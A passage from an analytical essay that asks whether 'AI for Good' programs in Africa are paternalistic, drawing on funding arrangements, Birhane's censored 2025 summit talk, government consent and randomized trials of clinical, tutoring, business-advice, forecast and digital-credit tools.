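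Masakhane has almost nothing in common with a civilizing mission when it comes to need and consent, because people who speak the languages decided what was missing and did the work. Its funding is a more mixed case. In 2025 Google's charitable arm gave $3 million to Masakhane's language hub for data and tools in more than 40 African languages. Masakhane publishes its data openly, so a startup in Lagos can use it without asking Google, which guards against dependence on one supplier. But open release doesn't make the gains equal, because Google can use the data too and has far more computing power to turn it into products.

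Some funders have also become concerned about lock-in. The partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation includes work on African languages, and the partners plan to release the resulting datasets. George cites a foundation director who told Reuters that governments' fear of being stuck with one company's product influenced this decision. African governments seem to have had some bargaining power here, even though they did not control the money.

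Masakhane can take foreign funding without being a front for Google, but African leadership alone doesn't make it independent. A volunteer network can survive losing a funder more easily than a hub that has to pay salaries. Masakhane could reduce Google's influence by finding several funders, including African governments. A ministry that uses Claude could similarly reduce its dependence on one company by using several.

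### How companies enter development policy

A company can influence a country's choices long before it signs a contract there. Gianluca Iazzolino and Nicole Stremlau interviewed more than 30 donors, officials, aid workers and executives between 2017 and 2022, with fieldwork in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa. They argue that AI for Good gives technology companies a role in development policy by treating political problems as technical ones. If poor school attendance is described as a shortage of data, the people with the best data tools become the experts on it, and questions about school fees or wages are overlooked. A technology company then builds the platform that collects the data, and the state comes to rely on it.

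They contrast this with the 1980s and before, when firms such as IBM sold governments computers for a payroll or a census without claiming to be developing anyone. Today consultancies and forums also promote AI for development. One consultant described part of the job as "helping government that can't make those decisions". The World Economic Forum, a Swiss organization with large companies as members, opened centres for technology policy in Rwanda and South Africa. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) describes the Rwandan centre as increasingly influential in testing policy on AI and data. Rwanda chooses its own priorities, but it draws them up alongside organizations with ties to the industry.

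One of Iazzolino and Stremlau's own examples shows the limits of this power, because schools were able to obstruct IBM's solution to a problem that IBM had defined. In 2014, IBM's laboratory in Nairobi launched Project Lucy to apply its Watson system to African problems. School attendance records were patchy, so the researchers considered using face recognition to establish who was in class. The idea ran into trouble before a pilot began. School heads opposed the scanners because school funding depended on the number of pupils, students saw them as surveillance, and the scanning was unreliable.

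Iazzolino and Stremlau's interviews are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how much they get. Officials may also have their own reasons for moving quickly. A policy specialist told the researchers that the Indian government's priority was to get applications to farmers first and talk about ethics later.

Companies have meanwhile been spending more, according to a report by the news site Rest of World. NextBillion summarized the report in August 2025 in *Big Tech's "AI for Good" Spending Increases in Africa. So Does Skepticism*. TechCabal's *AI for Good in Africa*, an opinion piece by the technology founder Peace Amaechi, mentions a $37 million commitment from Google and a new AI centre in Accra. Amaechi worries that African researchers carry out projects that others design, and that foreign firms then hire the best of these researchers.

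The companies and their partners describe the same spending as a way to avoid leaving Africa behind. Anthropic says its Rwandan partnerships prioritize "capacity building, responsible deployment, and local autonomy". allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports that Gates, in Rwanda in July 2026, warned that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries had benefited would deepen health inequality. This is a serious argument for early access, since medicines have often reached Africa years late, but it has no bearing on who should write the terms.

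### The 2025 summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that organizes the AI for Good summit in Geneva, invited Birhane to give a keynote there on 8 July 2025 about AI for social good as "the new face of technosolutionism". Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, organizers told her to change it substantially or give an onstage interview without slides.

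She went through the slides with them, removing mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changing "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also cut a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" above the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organizers told her to withdraw, then relented about ten minutes later.

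The ITU told Coda Story that speakers at the summit were free to give personal opinions on technology's place in society. It did not deny demanding cuts or dispute the details, which rest on Birhane's account. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she still named Microsoft and Google, accused them of working with governments that enable war crimes, and called her own appearance "a good start".

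Birhane also counted the 82 speakers on the main stage and found 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organizations. This is decent evidence about whose idea of "good" the summit favours. But the dispute was about military contracts, so we can learn little from it about whether a Rwandan nurse gets a tool that her ministry wanted.

### Invitation and consent

African leaders help host the summit as well as attend it. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce (ITU, 2026). Governments invite these companies and sometimes compete for them. Sofi calls Rwanda's policy a "calculated bet" that attracting big partners early will draw further investment. Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* that Kenya signed a declaration with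 Anthropic in September 2026 covering skills, research, safety and public services.

African governments can also buy technology from non-Western suppliers. According to Sofi, the Chinese company Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G network. Birhane's examples include Kenya's biometric identity scheme, the Johannesburg cameras, and Zimbabwe's use of a Chinese company for facial recognition in Harare. The Harare project has no Western benefactor either. These systems may well be oppressive, but a government that wants to watch its citizens can adopt them without being persuaded by foreigners on a civilizing mission.

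Governments have the most choice of supplier before they sign their first contract. Sofi writes that African governments now find it politically and financially prohibitive to leave Huawei. Foreign companies can also buy local suppliers. The German drug maker BioNTech, for example, now owns InstaDeep, an AI company that began in Tunisia.

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who teaches at Cornell University, made a deeper objection in *Against Decolonisation: Taking African Agency Seriously* (2022). He accepts decolonization as political independence but rejects the wider demand that Africans rid themselves of every idea, language or institution with a colonial past. In his view, that demand makes colonialism the centre of African history and overlooks what Africans have since chosen and adapted. He adds that individual rights and government by consent do not belong to the West, and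 that colonial rulers withheld them from Africans. Diagne's campaign for citizenship fits this argument.

Táíwò was not writing about AI, but his objection, applied to Rwanda, would be that critics who see a civilizing mission in an agreement Rwandan ministers sought are themselves assuming that Africans don't know their own interests. Sofi avoids this by saying that Rwanda "is not stumbling into AI dependency" and criticizing the lack of outside review.

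The usual reply is that a government's consent is not its citizens' consent. In Rwanda, Kagame won re-election in 2024 with 99% of the vote after courts and officials had kept prominent critics off the ballot, so his ministers' signature is weak evidence of what patients want. Uganda's government has agreed to give American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, George reports, although the agreement calls for them to receive only grouped data without names. Iazzolino and Stremlau add that people who depend on humanitarian aid often can't opt out of its data systems without risking their welfare or even their survival.

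Colonial rule also worked through local authorities, so an African signatory doesn't settle whether the analogy is sound. But Anthropic cannot depose Kagame, whereas the French could depose a chief who displeased them. When a president can refuse a program and his citizens can't, much of the fault is his. This version of Táíwò's point still holds, because it treats African rulers as responsible for what they sign.

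Rwandans do raise the issue in public. In October 2026 a Kigali newspaper ran Carl Mabuka's column *Who Has Ultimate Control of the Ai Tools We Are Using* (allAfrica, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a new housekeeper who, only trying to help, lets herself into the neighbour's home and shares his private papers. Kenyans have been able to go further and sue. In 2020 the High Court barred the biometric identity scheme from collecting DNA and made the rest of the scheme conditional on proper regulation. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal temporarily allowed a $2.5 billion health agreement with the United States to go ahead during a continuing challenge to its terms, which include American access to Kenyan health data systems.

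## Whether the programs help and whether people want them

In 2026, Birhane asked for sound evidence that "AI for good" does good, and told the AI Now Institute that AI summits had hardly discussed the question. It got a little more attention at the India AI Impact Summit, where J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, held a day-long seminar on measuring the effects of AI for social good. Lorvo (2026) puts the audience at several thousand in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit*.

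A few trials have reported results. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets a tool, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the tool and not to differences between people who wanted it and people who didn't. The trials of chatbots and clinical assistants described here used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. A current tool might do better, though some of the problems came from how people used the advice.

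### Clinical advice in Nairobi and Pakistan

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, rather than a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red alert before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of that group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County.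 The physicians also judged errors from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes could improve the notes more than the care.

A randomized trial in the same clinics, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, suggests that this is roughly what happened. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range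 from 13 fewer failures to one more.

The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible. Measuring an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The notes did improve, as did the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in them. The model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

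The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The clinics are private, urban and already well audited, so a rural public clinic might benefit more from the tool or have more trouble using it.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases, and the panel thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Some patients may have received worse care because officers were free to overrule the advice.

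A trial in Pakistan shows why doctors' freedom to overrule AI is still worth having. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4o and some with only conventional resources. Those using GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 42.6%. GPT-4o alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. But according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the study's leaders teach, doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs or context that it seems to have missed.

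In a second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases. Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output, and none had to use the advice. The cases were written and involved no patients, and the Nairobi results suggest that better reasoning on paper may not make people healthier.

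### Students, shopkeepers and farmers

The most encouraging result comes from Benin City in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 trial of a six-week after-school English program in nine public schools. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher supervised. Those who won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. The median effect on overall test scores in education trials in poorer countries is 0.10 standard deviations.

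It is unclear how much of this the chatbot achieved. The students who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the program may have worked partly because it gave the others up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Also, 36% of students with a place and 50% of those without never took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers corrected for this, but leaving out one large school halved the gain in the total score.

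De Simone and colleagues, who work for the World Bank and received funding from the Mastercard Foundation, equate the gains to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That comparison reflects both how much students learned in six weeks and how little they learn in an ordinary year. Students from better-off homes gained more, perhaps because some poorer students had hardly used a computer before.

The gap was wider among small business owners in Kenya. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers describe recruiting 640 owners in 2023 and giving half of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. Four in five had never used such a tool. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing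 badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. Harvard, Berkeley and several charitable funds paid for the work.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-generated forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized comparison within this program in the state of Odisha, where some areas got voice calls as well as texts. Both groups received the forecast, so the comparison can show whether adding calls helps, but not how much the forecast itself helps.

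A separate trial in 250 villages in Telangana, summarized in J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, compared farmers who received a forecast with farmers who didn't. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted 22% less land, and those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21% more. Overall, households with the forecast consumed 7% more food per person. The Gates Foundation, the British government and the World Bank were among the partners. The forecast came from a German climate institute, and J-PAL doesn't describe it as AI, so the trial supports giving farmers accurate forecasts, whether or not they are made with AI.

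### Loans by phone

Birhane has also argued that digital credit extracts money from the poor. Digital credit means small, short-term loans that people apply for and receive by phone, usually at high interest. The lender typically uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Mobile money services such as Kenya's M-Pesa differ in that they let customers send their own money to one another, which requires no credit scoring.

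Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied a Nigerian lender that scores applicants from data on their smartphones and charges 15% to 22% a month. The lender approved a random half of 46,937 new applicants whatever their score, and applied its usual cut-off to the rest. About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants. Automatic approval raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression. It made no large difference, good or bad, to income, spending or women's economic power. The Gates Foundation was one of the funders.

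The trial most affected people the algorithm would have turned down, so it is good evidence about loans but poor evidence for the scoring. Lenders score people on whether they will repay, not on whether a loan would help them. Nearly a quarter of borrowers defaulted at least once.

Studies in Kenya and Malawi compared people just above and just below a lender's cut-off score, who should otherwise be much alike. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* covers M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that runs through M-Pesa. Households that qualified for its loans coped better with financial shocks and spent more on education, but they did not save more or acquire more productive assets. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found no harm to borrowers' financial well-being, although the loan terms were often opaque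 (*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*). When borrowers learned more about the high fees and the risks of default, they wanted the loans more.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a 2024 summary of the research, reports that the average borrower felt slightly better but was not financially better off. In half of the studies on welfare, the average loan was under $3, which is too little to change a borrower's finances much. These results contradict the claim that digital credit is purely extractive, but they also give little support to lenders who promise a way out of poverty.

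The same summary cites a lot of descriptive evidence of debt stress, hidden charges, fraud and predatory debt collection. An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a minority, and a lender that lets economists randomize its approvals is unlikely to be among the worst. A borrower may also feel better while paying over 200% a year to a company that profits from the loan, so part of Birhane's complaint still holds.

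### Who agrees to take part

The trials offer some clues about whether people want these tools. At Penda, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined to join the study after researchers told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians. In Benin City, about half of the eligible students applied for the after-school program. Of the Nigerian borrowers surveyed, 94% did not regret taking a loan.

But sick people in a waiting room have other concerns besides data policy, and the Nigerian researchers reached only people who answered a text message. Their sample was about 3% of the applicants in the trial, and three-quarters of the sample were men.

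GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) describes a pilot in which the charity, which gives poor people cash with no conditions, offered some recipients in rural Rwanda a chatbot with no set purpose. They used it to plan businesses, handle family conflicts and ask questions they could not take to anyone else. A foundation that the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings helped set up paid for the work. Because it was only a pilot, it can't show that the chatbot improved their lives. Outsiders still decided to offer a chatbot, but recipients used it for needs that no program designer had picked.

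The wider public's views are harder to establish. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reviewed 150 studies and found that hopes and fears varied by place. Writing on Africa stressed job losses and technological dependence on the West, and concerns in South Africa included foreign companies controlling local data. In Kenya, people hoped AI would help farming and finance but feared surveillance by their own government. In Japan and China, the literature was more optimistic, presenting AI as a way to help care for the elderly or to achieve technological leadership.

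Frimpong reviewed academic and policy literature in English and did not poll anyone, so the review is better evidence of what scholars and officials worry about than of what ordinary Africans think. Because some of that literature uses the term "data colonialism", it can't serve as independent evidence that ordinary Africans share Couldry and Mejias's view.

Opinion polls about these programs would have trouble reaching many people. According to BIGD's *Bridging the AI Divide*, only 24% of women and 37% of men in Tanzania say they have mobile internet, so an online poll there would miss most adults, and more women than men. Phone interviews reach more people, but they still leave out those who have no phone or whose relatives control their phone. These are often the people development programs are most intended to help.

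The wording of poll questions also matters. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will do more good than harm has not agreed to let a health ministry send their records to an American company. To find out whether people trust foreign companies with their data, a pollster would have to name the company, the records and the purpose, and offer a realistic alternative.

### Benefit and consent

A trial measures whether people who were offered a tool did better than people who were not, on outcomes that the researchers chose. In Benin City, the final test covered both AI and English, and students gained more on AI. The trial can't show whether teenagers there need to know about AI, because that is a decision about goals. Parents signed consent forms for the chatbot sessions, but the forms did not let them choose between a chatbot and, say, more English teachers.

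A program's results therefore neither prove nor refute the charge of paternalism. Even if Lomidine had prevented sleeping sickness, the French teams would still have injected villagers without asking them. The Kenyan business owners could ignore any advice they disliked, yet the weaker ones did worse because of which suggestions they chose to follow.

Evidence about whether a program is paternalistic comes from who started it and who can change it, regardless of how well it works. Penda, a Nairobi social enterprise, had been building software to guide its clinicians since 2019. It chose OpenAI's model before the company offered free credits, and it designed its tool, AI Consult, so that it could switch to another model. Penda's clinicians helped shape the tool, but its patients could only agree or decline to take part in the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product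 was outside its remit.
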